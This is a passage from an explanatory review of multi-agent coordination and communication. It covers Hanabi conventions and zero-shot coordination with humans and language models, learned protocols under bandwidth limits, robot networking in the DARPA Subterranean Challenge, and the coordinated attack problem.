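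The first controller often moves the value away from zero, even though part of its job is to reduce it, because the second controller can read +4 or −4 reliably through the noise. The adjustment is both an action and a signal, and a plan that ignores the signal incurs more than twice the penalty. This doesn't happen at every penalty setting and noise level. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) is about where linear rules stop being the best.

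### Partners trained apart

A team that relies on implicit signals needs an agreed way to interpret them. Agents that train together develop one without anyone specifying it, but it may be arbitrary. If "a red hint means play your first card" works well, "a blue hint means play your first card" would work equally well, and each training run settles on one convention by chance.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 two-player agents with the same algorithm but different random seeds and network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners but only 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one run's convention, a hint about the fifth colour meant that the partner should discard its first card. An agent from another run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card.

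Hand-written programs can fail in the same way. Bard and colleagues tried to pair a learned agent with SmartBot, a program that assumes its partner follows the same rules. SmartBot crashed in every game because the learned agent made moves that those rules excluded. After some simple fixes, the pair scored 0.

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. The nine are indistinguishable, so strangers who choose among them match one time in nine and score 0.11 points on average. They should both pick the tenth lever, although a pair that trained together would have no reason to.

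Self-play chooses policies π₁ and π₂ to maximise their joint score J(π₁, π₂). Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 permutations of the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours randomly relabelled in its own way, so a convention that depends on red in particular no longer works.

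This raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. When the agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, the average rose to 22.07, and scores with familiar partners stayed at about 24. But some private conventions survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are rearranged.

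Larger teams and less similar partners lowered scores again. In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), three-player teams of Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with familiar partners and 17.36 when all three came from different runs. In teams with a bot that imitated human players, they scored 12.18. As an alternative, the paper proposes that agents first learn to interpret a partner's past moves as if they had been random, so that hints carry only their literal meaning. Later stages of training add further inferences.

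### Playing with people

In Hu and colleagues' study, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, including points from games in which they lost all their lives. This happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent.

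Playing with strangers is hard for people too. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents scored higher with unfamiliar human partners than human experts did. The experts had each played for more than 500 hours, but many advanced players mostly play with people they know. With expert partners, the human experts did clearly better than the AI agents, although each group played only a few games.

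Tests with people are expensive and difficult to repeat, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) uses bots in place of human players. The bots learned to imitate human play from more than 147,000 games on an online Hanabi site, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from human style. An agent trained by off-belief learning, without seeing any human play, scored 21.04 in two-player games with these bots, compared with 22.76 for the bots themselves.

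Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025. It averaged 5.43 points, or 9.91 when its prompt described the conventions that players on the site use. Its median score was 0 in both cases, so it lost all its lives in at least half of the games. In three-player games it scored about 14.5 points with or without the description.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the team's final score in Hanabi only weakly predicted how people felt about their AI teammate, even though the game gives them little else to judge it by.

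### Language models as players

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models, mostly from 2025, in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best, including OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok-3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced human players. Teams kept their points even after losing all their lives.

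The models earned those scores with an updated list of what each card could still be. When they had to track this themselves, using notes from their previous turn, o3 scored 1.2 points lower on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini each scored about 3.7 lower.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams of o4-mini players with one Grok-3-mini player. These teams scored between the averages for all-o4-mini teams (11.3) and all-Grok teams (14.9), instead of collapsing as the separately trained agents had. The result is encouraging but covers only one pair of models. At these scores, the models may also have had few elaborate conventions that could clash.

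In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) looked for clashes more directly with a much smaller game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. If they haven't agreed on what the light means, Bob's guess earns 0 points on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5, so Alice should remove the wall.

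In one game, Gemini 3 Pro identified any meaning for the light as arbitrary, then treated "cat" as the usual meaning of "on". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural meaning. Similar mismatches caused most of the failures when Hayler and colleagues tested language models on a reduced version of Hanabi. For example, the receiver sometimes took a hint as a signal to play every card it pointed out, when the giver had meant something else.

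When the models were all instructed to avoid arbitrary conventions, they consistently chose the wall. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played. Newer models did not always do better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

In the newest results, models write programs to play for them. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model two hours to write and improve a Hanabi program, which could practise only with itself. Some models also received a written guide to basic human conventions. The table gives average two-player scores, counting a game as 0 if the team lost all its lives. The last two columns show results with Dizdarević and colleagues' bots and with a community-made bot that follows the guide's conventions.

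| Agent | With itself | With a separate run | With bots trained on human games | With the convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
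| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The second row shows why testing agents with partners from separate training runs isn't enough. Extra randomness in training almost eliminated the gap between familiar and separately trained partners, yet these agents did worse than ordinary self-play agents when paired with bots trained on human games. They had all learned compatible conventions, but not the ones people use.

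The guide raised Fable's score with the convention-following bot to within a point of the 21.05 the bot scores when paired with itself. It slightly lowered Fable's score with the other bots, which learned from players who mix basic conventions with more advanced ones. The agent in the last row did best with both kinds of bot. It learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote using the guide.

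Even without the guide, Fable scored almost three times as much with the convention-following bot as the off-belief agent did. One likely reason is that the models' training data included descriptions of human conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested four models on these conventions, and the models scored between 83% and 89% on recall but were less reliable at applying the conventions to example hands. Programs written by different models may work well together partly because the models were trained on the same texts.

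## Teams trained under a bandwidth budget

Hints in Hanabi have a literal meaning before players add conventions to them. Researchers also train teams on channels whose signals mean nothing at first, until the team develops its own protocol. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) tried this in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a riddle about prisoners and the smallest possible channel, a single bit.

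A warden lets several prisoners agree on a plan, then puts them in separate cells. Each day he picks one at random, possibly the same one as the day before, and takes them to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner sees whether the bulb is on, can switch it on or off, and can announce that everyone has visited the room. If the announcement is true, all the prisoners go free, and if it is false, they all die. In the version used for training, a correct announcement earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and running out of time earns nothing. Teams of three have 6 days and teams of four have 10.

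One bit is enough for three prisoners, because "off" can mean that one has visited and "on" that two have. The visitor on the first day leaves the bulb off. The next new visitor turns it on, and anyone who has been there before leaves it alone. A new visitor who finds the bulb on must be the third, and announces that all three have visited. This plan succeeds whenever the warden picks all three prisoners within 6 days, so it earns 0.74 points on average. Without the bulb, whoever is in the room on the last day could make the announcement as a guess, which earns 0.48 on average.

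With four prisoners, the bulb's two states can't show whether one, two or three have already visited, so the prisoners must also take the date into account. Foerster and colleagues' formula gives 4^88,572 possible policies for each prisoner in this case.

### Learning a protocol with RIAL and DIAL

Foerster and colleagues compared two training methods. The first, Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning (RIAL), treats a message as one more kind of action. Each agent's neural network has a memory and estimates the future reward of every action and every message. The agent usually chooses the action and the message with the highest estimates, and occasionally tries others at random. Training then moves the estimates closer to the rewards that follow.

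RIAL's weakness is that the sender learns only from the team's reward. Like a new kind of hint in Hanabi, a useful message brings no reward at first, so the sender may abandon it too early.

Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL) gives the sender more feedback. Designers can often train all the agents together on one computer, even if the agents will later have only a narrow channel. DIAL uses this freedom as follows:

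1. During training, the sender's network produces a real number instead of a bit. The system adds random noise to it and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
2. The receiver's network takes this number as an input when it estimates the value of its actions.
3. Training compares the estimate with the reward and calculates how a small change in the number would have changed the receiver's error. This rate of change is a gradient.
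4. The gradient passes back through the channel and adjusts the sender's network.
5. After training, the sender transmits 1 if its number is positive and 0 otherwise.

The noise makes intermediate values unreliable, so the sender's network learns to produce extreme ones, which lose little information when rounded to a single bit.

A smaller game shows why the gradient helps. Agents A and B each hold a random bit. A sends one bit to B, and B picks one of two actions. One action earns 1 point and the other loses 1, and whether their bits match determines which is which. Until B can interpret the message, both of A's messages earn 0 on average, so RIAL gives A no reason to prefer either. The gradient also depends on B's bit and B's action, so it shows whether a higher or lower number from A would have improved B's estimate. These corrections don't cancel out over many rounds.

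With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal protocol within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL was faster. With four, DIAL did best when all agents used copies of one network, while RIAL with a separate network for each agent did no better than a team without messages. Sharing a network helps because the agents don't have to discover the same protocol independently. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016) had earlier tested agents on the same riddle, and most of its runs with four prisoners beat the strategy of announcing on the last day.

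DIAL's advantage was greater in a game with handwritten digits. Two agents each saw one digit and had to name the other agent's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. Distinguishing ten digits takes at least 3.3 bits, so four are enough if the agents agree on a code. DIAL learned a binary code, but RIAL did not. The reward came only at the end, so RIAL had to find a whole sequence of messages by trial and error.

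### Compressing the message

On a larger channel, agents can save bandwidth by making their messages shorter, sending them less often or letting fewer agents speak. Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, used the information bottleneck, a general method for keeping only the useful part of a signal. If H is everything the sender knows and M is its message, training maximises

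expected reward − λ × I(H; M),

where I(H; M) is the mutual information between the two. The weight λ acts as a price per bit. A detail stays in the message only if it raises the team's reward by more than it costs.

Calculating I(H; M) directly would require the overall distribution of messages, which is hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound. The sender produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in its message, and draws the number from that bell curve. Training then measures how far this curve is from a fixed one with mean 0 and standard deviation σ₀. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one number is

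½ × [(σ² + μ²)/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²)].

Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits, and its average over all situations is never less than the mutual information.

Suppose the trace agent from the online shop sends a number near +0.9 for "payment" and near −0.9 for "stock", with σ = 0.45 and σ₀ = 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1.16 bits, slightly more than the 1 bit that the finding contains, and the receiver misreads the sign about 2% of the time. With means of +5 and −5, the receiver would almost never misread the sign, but the penalty would rise to 18.6 bits. If the trace agent drew its number from the fixed curve whatever it had found, the penalty would be zero, but the receiver would learn nothing about the finding. The penalty therefore favours signals that are only as distinct as the receiver needs.

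The fixed curve also affects how much capacity the messages need. Raising its variance from 1 to 10 adds 1.66 bits of entropy per number. In a task where agents had to spread out over landmarks, a variance of 1 worked best. Wang and colleagues suggest that tighter compression removed useful information and looser compression left in distracting material.

They also had teams of four predators chase two prey, with predators and prey trained by different methods. Their predators scored highest against four of the five prey teams, but against prey trained with SchedNet, a method described below, they scored 22.7 while a rival's predators scored 32.5.

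### Sending only when something has changed

A compressed message is still wasteful if it repeats the previous one. Hu and colleagues, whose formula for messages on a noiseless line appeared in the first section, trained agents to stay silent unless a new message would help:

1. At each step, an agent turns its observation into a message.
2. A second network, the gate, compares this message with the last one the agent sent and decides whether to send it.
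3. If the gate stays closed, the other agents continue to use the last message they received.

The line limits how often the gate may open, because with bandwidth B and K signal levels it carries at most 2B log₂ K / H(M) symbols per second. The message entropy H(M) is unknown, so Hu and colleagues substitute the entropy of a bell curve with the same variance σ², which is the highest possible for that variance. If N agents write to each other F times per second, with L symbols per message and a probability p of sending, they produce N(N − 1)LFp symbols per second. The cap on p is therefore

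p ≤ 4B log₂ K / [N(N − 1)LF × log(2πeσ²)].

In Hu and colleagues' first test, B was 170, K was 2, and two agents could send six-symbol messages 45 times per second. With a variance of 0.69, they calculate that agents can send messages in at most about 50% of steps, using a base-2 logarithm in the numerator and a natural logarithm in the denominator. With base 2 in both, the cap would be about 35%, or 38% with the slightly lower variance measured after training. The trained agents sent messages in 46% of steps, which is below the published cap but above the corrected one.

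Training enforces the cap by subtracting a penalty from the reward each time the gate opens. The penalty rises when the agents send too much and falls when they send too little.

In this test, each agent had to reach a moving destination that only its teammate could see. With limited sending, the gated agents needed 16.5 steps on average, compared with 16.2 when they communicated at every step. Three other methods limited to the same sending rate needed 34 to 39 steps. With less bandwidth, the gated agents sent messages in 14% of steps and still performed close to their best.

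In one case, an agent saw its teammate's destination move but sent nothing, because the old message still led the teammate in the right direction. It sent a new message only when the old one would have misled the teammate. Like the codes based on silence in the tiger problem, this depends on reliable delivery, because the receiver will keep following the old message if an update is lost.

### Choosing who speaks

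On a shared radio channel, agents also have to decide who transmits. In *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019) presented SchedNet, in which each agent's network calculates a weight from its own observation. The k agents with the highest weights broadcast, and all agents then act on the messages they receive. Agents can approximate this selection without a central controller by using the carrier-sensing methods used in Wi-Fi.

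Choosing the top k is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through, so training has to handle this selection separately. SchedNet uses a critic, a network that sees the full state during training and estimates future rewards. The critic learns how the weights affect the team's reward, and its estimates guide the networks that set the weights. The agents do not need the critic after training.

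Kim and colleagues tested SchedNet on a team of four predators hunting a single prey, only one of which could broadcast at each step. One predator could see a 5 × 5 area and the others only 3 × 3. In a sample of 25 steps, SchedNet gave the predator with the wider view 14 turns to broadcast and the others 3 or 4 each. The team performed 43% better than one trained to take turns in a fixed order. In a two-agent navigation task, the improvement was 32%.

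Scheduling and event triggering did about equally well in Hu and colleagues' predator tests. With three predators and a sending rate of about one in three, SchedNet took 55.0 steps and the gated agents took 54.6. In the two-agent navigation task, however, SchedNet took 39.5 steps and the gated agents took 16.5. Each agent in that task needs information that only the other has, so letting one send means keeping the other from sending. The gated agents could fall back on the last message they had received.

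### Compression on a message graph

In the methods described so far, agents mostly broadcast to the whole team. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead started from a method that learns a sparse message graph, and compressed the messages sent along its edges. They measured the budget as a ratio r, the number of values in a message divided by the number in an observation. With 82 values in an observation and r = 0.05, a message has about four values.

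Their method, BVME, also uses a KL penalty. Each agent combines its neighbours' messages, converts the result into a set of means and standard deviations, and draws random values from the bell curves they define. Its policy uses these values during training. When Duan and colleagues gave the policy only the means, the win rate fell from 88% to 82% in one battle from the video game StarCraft II, and from 80% to 72% in another. The penalty was less effective in that version because the means could carry detailed information without noise to blur it.

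The fixed distribution in the penalty is very narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less. Narrowness alone doesn't limit information, because the network could shrink its values and its noise by the same factor and incur the same penalty as with a wider distribution. It limits information only because BVME also sets a minimum noise level.

| StarCraft II battle | Sparse graph, r = 0.30 | With BVME, r = 0.05 |
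|---|---|---|
| Mixed team of eight | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| Eight marines against nine | 78.8% | 84.1% |

In the table, BVME has higher win rates even though its messages were 83% smaller. At an equal ratio of 0.05, it won 5–10% more often than the uncompressed sparse-graph method in these two battles. At ratios of 0.125 and 0.15, it learned slightly worse than that method in the battle against nine marines. Duan and colleagues suggest that plain messages are sufficient at this size, so the penalty only hinders learning.

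BVME helped much less when every agent could message every other agent. At a ratio of 0.05, it made no difference to the win rate in the first battle and raised it from 80% to 82% in the second. An agent that hears from the whole team can often use one message to fill a gap in another, so each message matters less than it does on a sparse graph.

The gains also depend on the settings. Across nine combinations of penalty weight and curve width, win rates varied by 6–10 percentage points, about as much as BVME gained over the uncompressed method. The best combination was different for each battle.

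### Separating messages from decisions

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, argue that some teams do badly on a small budget mainly because of how their networks are designed, rather than because they communicate less. In many designs, a network uses the same list of numbers as its message and as the basis for its own decisions, so shortening the message also leaves the agent with less information about its own situation.

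In the SLIM method, each agent encodes its observation and passes the full encoding to its own policy. A separate network produces a short message from the same encoding. The agents exchange these messages before they act in the same step. In tasks where past observations matter, each agent also stores every message sent so far and learns which ones to pay attention to.

To compare different designs, Canesse and colleagues define a normalised bandwidth β:

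fraction of the team that an agent writes to × rounds per step × numbers per message ≤ β.

With β = 8, a team has several options:

- Every agent writes to the whole team once, with 8 numbers per message: 1 × 1 × 8 = 8.
- Every agent writes to the whole team in two rounds, with 4 numbers per message: 1 × 2 × 4 = 8.
- Every agent writes to half the team in two rounds, with 8 numbers per message: 0.5 × 2 × 8 = 8.

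In a team of ten, each option comes to 80 numbers per agent per step, or 800 for the whole team, counting a separate copy for each recipient and counting the sender as a recipient. With twenty agents and the same β, each agent may send 160 numbers and the team 3,200. The same β therefore allows a heavier load on the network in a larger team. The measure also leaves out delays, lost messages and competition for the channel. Even β = 1 allows a message of one real number, which usually takes 32 bits, compared with one bit for the prisoners' bulb.

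Canesse and colleagues tested SLIM against four earlier methods. In Predator-Prey, agents with a limited view look for stationary prey. In Traffic Junction, cars that cannot see each other must cross without colliding. In Navigation, agents that cannot see each other must reach separate goals. The table shows average results with a generous budget of β = 64. CommFormer did not learn the navigation task.

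| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy (steps) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium (steps) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | – | 0.81 |

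Canesse and colleagues then lowered β in stages from 64 to 1 and retrained every method at each level. When β fell from 64 to 8, SLIM's time in Predator-Prey rose only slightly, from 4.97 to 5.01 steps in the easy version and from 12.57 to 13.1 in the medium one. Its performance in Traffic Junction dropped a little on the smallest budgets. CommFormer was competitive at first but deteriorated significantly as the budget shrank. CommNet and IC3Net either scored low throughout or collapsed quickly. TarMAC remained fairly stable only in Navigation.

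Bandwidth doesn't explain all the differences. With β = 64, CommNet succeeded far less often on the easy junction than on the medium one, and its easy-junction results varied widely between training runs. Some of those runs probably failed to learn for reasons unrelated to the channel.

### Did the methods get the same budget?

A method trained for a narrow channel has an unfair advantage over one that meets the limit only after training. The studies differ in how well they avoid this:

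| Method | What the budget limits | Budget for the methods it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck (Wang and colleagues) | Variance of the messages | Main test of tighter limits: rival trained without a limit |
| Event triggering (Hu and colleagues) | Probability of sending | Same sending probability |
| SchedNet (Kim and colleagues) | Speakers per step and message size | Fixed turns: same limits in training. DIAL: trained without turn-taking |
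| BVME (Duan and colleagues) | Numbers per message | Same ratio in the main comparison |
| SLIM (Canesse and colleagues) | β | Same β, with a new training run at each level |

Wang and colleagues simulated a narrower channel by reducing the variance of the messages after training. The rival method's performance collapsed, but it had never encountered such messages. The test shows that agents should train under the limits they will face, but it is weaker evidence about which training method is best. Similarly, Kim and colleagues attribute DIAL's poor result with one speaker per step partly to outdated messages, which its agents had not learned to handle.

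It is unclear how many numbers BVME sends across each edge. The paper's appendix lists a width of 128 for the message-passing layers in every experiment, which seems to conflict with messages of only a few values. After training, the agents use the means without noise, so the KL penalty no longer limits what a message can carry.

SLIM's comparison is the most even, but Canesse and colleagues chose or checked each method's training settings at β = 64. The earlier methods might have done better on small budgets with settings tuned for those budgets.

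### Do the agents use their messages?

A team can also meet its budget with messages that no other agent uses. Communication requires both positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*.

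In one study, pairs of agents trained on simple games in which each agent picks an action and a table gives the rewards for every combination. The agents' interests only partly agreed. Both saw the tables, which changed every round, and they exchanged messages before acting. One agent's messages clearly indicated what it was about to do. In games with four actions per agent, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action was 0.51.

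The researchers then replaced every message with a random one before it arrived and trained new agents. The senders' original messages still predicted the senders' actions almost as well, with a value of 0.49, although no receiver could have learned anything from them. This happened because the same internal layers of the network produced both the action and the message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When each agent had separate networks for the two, the value fell to 0.12.

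Lowe and colleagues measure listening directly with the causal influence of communication. They hold the situation fixed, change only the message and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. Suppose a receiver picks a certain action 90% of the time after one message and 10% after another, and the two messages are equally likely. The mutual information between message and action is then 0.53 bits. If the receiver acts the same way after both messages, the mutual information is 0. In the games with four actions, changing the message had almost no effect in 98% of cases. The receivers could already predict the other agent's action from the tables, so they learned little from the messages.

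Measuring the correlation between messages and the receiver's actions across many games can miss real listening. Suppose the sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always chooses the best reply. If the best reply depends on a payoff table that changes between games, each message will lead to every action about equally often, so the correlation disappears. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, reports that among such measures, only high causal influence is both necessary and sufficient for positive listening.

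Cutting the channel after training can instead make messages seem more useful than they were. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a team may do worse when all its messages become zeros even if the messages never contained anything useful. Hu and colleagues' test of their message memory has this weakness because they replaced missing messages with zeros, although the policy had been trained with a message at every step. The drop in performance may therefore partly reflect the unfamiliar input.

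A safer test is to train a second team without a channel and compare the scores, as Foerster and colleagues did with the prisoners. If the team with messages scores higher, it is using the channel. Equal scores don't show that the channel is unused, because the team without one may reach the same score through a shared convention.

SLIM's results would be easier to interpret alongside those of a team that sends no messages. Its stable scores on small budgets could mean that short messages contain everything the team needs, or that the team needs little communication. Every method Canesse and colleagues tested sends messages, so their results cannot separate these explanations. Turning off the store of past messages at β = 8 lengthened the medium Predator-Prey task from 13.1 to 14.3 steps. But the store also contains the agent's own messages and is its only memory of earlier steps, so some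 of the extra steps may come from agents forgetting what they saw themselves.

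## The DARPA Subterranean Challenge: robots with failing radio links

In the Subterranean Challenge, rock and concrete limited communication by blocking radio signals, whereas researchers had set the limits themselves in the training experiments. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held the competition between 2019 and 2021 to improve robots that could search underground spaces ahead of rescuers. After rounds in a coal mine and an abandoned nuclear power plant, eight teams met in September 2021 for the final in a former limestone mine in Kentucky. The course combined tunnels, caves and man-made structures with stairs and corridors.

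*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. Each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, such as backpacks, phones and mannequins representing survivors. A team scored one point for each report that gave the correct type of object and a location within 5 metres of its true position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. During the run, only one person, the human supervisor, could communicate with the robots, from a base station outside the course. All reports went through that station, so a team scored nothing for an object found deep in a cave until information about it reached the station.

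| Team | Points | Main ways of keeping in touch |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | Rover on a fibre cable, relay nodes, timed trips out of range |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | Relay nodes, maps shared between robots |
| MARBLE | 18 | Relay nodes, partial maps, fast reconnection |
| Explorer | 17 | Relay nodes (24 on board in earlier rounds) |
| CoSTAR | 13 | Relay nodes |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 | Three radio systems, one with relay nodes |
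| Coordinated Robotics | 2 | Wi-Fi, fibre links, relay nodes |
| Robotika | 2 | Wi-Fi and long-range radio |

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied, and CERBERUS won the $2 million first prize because it scored its last point earlier, with more than a minute left, while CSIRO Data61 had less than 30 seconds left. According to DARPA, CSIRO Data61 ran a few hours after CERBERUS and did not know what score it had to beat.

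Seven of the eight teams brought relay nodes, so having them doesn't explain the ranking. The scores also depended on how well the robots moved, recognised objects and made maps. Each team had one scored run, and nobody repeated it with perfect radio links, so there is no full-information baseline. The teams' own records give a better idea of how the failing links hurt their performance.

### Extending the link

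A relay node is a small radio that a robot drops along its way. Robots and nodes form a mesh network, in which each radio can forward messages for the others, so a message can travel around corners in several hops. Good positions for the nodes are hard to predict, which *NeBula* (2021), from Team CoSTAR, attributes to limited lines of sight, the complex reflection and scattering of signals, and the lack of a map.

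CERBERUS parked a rover near the point where the tunnel, cave and urban sections met, and connected it to the base station with an optical fibre. Two of the team's four walking robots carried four nodes each. The team dropped only three of the eight because the supervisor, who had to decide when and where to drop each one, was too busy with the other robots and their reports. Tranzatto and colleagues think the team could have received reports sooner with more nodes, but only if the robots had dropped them automatically.

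MARBLE did automate this step. *Heterogeneous Ground-Air Autonomous Vehicle Networking in Austere Environments* (Biggie and McGuire, 2022) describes how two walking robots went ahead while two wheeled robots followed, carrying six nodes each. The network software prioritized connecting quickly over finding the best route. In early tests, it restored a broken link in about 1 second, compared with 10 seconds for a common alternative. A robot could therefore deliver its data during brief contact, without stopping.

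*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes how Coordinated Robotics used whole robots as relays in an earlier round. The supervisor steered a robot by video until the picture failed, backed it into range, and then drove the next robot past it, so each extension of the network required leaving a robot behind as a relay.

### Sending less

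In earlier rounds, MARBLE's robots sent complete maps, which filled the channel and delayed reports of objects. In the final, they sent only the new parts of the map, and the base station received 125.2 megabytes from them in total, including maps. Biggie and McGuire estimate that sending a full map every second would have taken 5.4 gigabytes. Over an hour, that averages 12 megabits per second, more than the roughly 10 that the network could carry.

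The robots also ranked their messages. Object reports, position updates and commands went first, then pieces of map, and finally grainy pictures from each robot's front camera, one per second. These pictures made up 51.6 of the 125.2 megabytes, and they helped the supervisor find objects that the detection software had missed. But each robot ranked only its own messages, so one robot's pictures could still delay another robot's position updates.

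The average rate was less than 0.3 megabits per second. Biggie and McGuire conclude that they were too cautious and left bandwidth unused, although the average includes times when robots were out of range. MARBLE's engineers had to decide beforehand what the supervisor would need, unlike the teams that learned to compress their messages.

### Working out of contact

CERBERUS let its robots explore beyond radio range for 5 to 13 minutes at a time. When the time ran out, a robot turned back and delivered its stored reports once it reconnected. The return trip could take as long as the trip out. If the supervisor had not set a time, the robot turned back as soon as it lost the connection. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) gives a limit of 10 minutes out of range for CoSTAR's robots.

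Two practice runs give a rough idea of how much this freedom helped. On the first day, CERBERUS let one robot explore out of range, and the team scored 7 points. On the second day, all the robots had to stay in range. They covered less new ground, and the team scored 6. However, DARPA had rearranged the course overnight, and the team had changed some of its software.

Losing contact could also leave a robot stuck. In the final, moving obstacles blocked two CERBERUS robots as they retraced their steps. Both kept attempting the manoeuvre, which only the supervisor could cancel. One robot was in range, so he cancelled its manoeuvre and sent it to explore elsewhere. The other was out of range, so he did not realise it was stuck, and it stayed there for the rest of the run.

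The supervisor's limited attention also caused delays, so more contact with the robots would not have removed them all. CERBERUS scored no points between minutes 15 and 33, while the supervisor directed robots and worked through a backlog of reports. One robot had sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes because its detection threshold was too low.

CERBERUS's robots did not share their detections with each other, so two of them could report the same object. CSIRO Data61's robots shared maps and used them to divide up the work. The two teams had equal scores, but they also differed in their robots, sensors and software, so the scores don't show whether sharing helped.

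### The coordinated attack problem

A robot that has lost contact can still search a tunnel alone. Acting at the same moment is harder for two robots that can plan only over a link that may lose messages. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem, which Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain with a story about two generals.

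Two generals camp on separate hills above a valley held by their enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

General A proposes an attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A does not know this, so B sends back a confirmation. But now B does not know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that as well, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of messages is enough, by induction on the number delivered before the attack:

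1. If no message arrives, B does not know about the plan, so the generals cannot attack together.
2. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sent the last message then attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The plan guarantees that neither general attacks alone. The receiver must therefore attack even if the last message goes missing.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough. This contradicts step 2.

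The proof holds even if every message arrives, because it only requires that the generals consider a loss possible. If each message were certain to arrive within an hour, one would be enough.

The generals lack common knowledge of the attack. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means "everyone knows φ", then common knowledge of φ is

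Cφ = Eφ ∧ EEφ ∧ EEEφ ∧ …

Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, but each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge about what the other side knows. *Common knowledge revisited* gives their more general result that, when delivery is not guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

A public announcement, by contrast, can create common knowledge at once. Suppose two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that someone is muddy, but neither can be sure that the other knows it. Their father announces that at least one is muddy and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Each child then realises that the other would have said yes on seeing a clean forehead, so both can answer yes when he asks again. If he had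 told each child in private, neither could have worked it out.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that a hundred confirmations can be no better than none, though one might expect them to be almost as good as common knowledge. The numbers below come from Vanderschraaf and Sillari's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* (2022).

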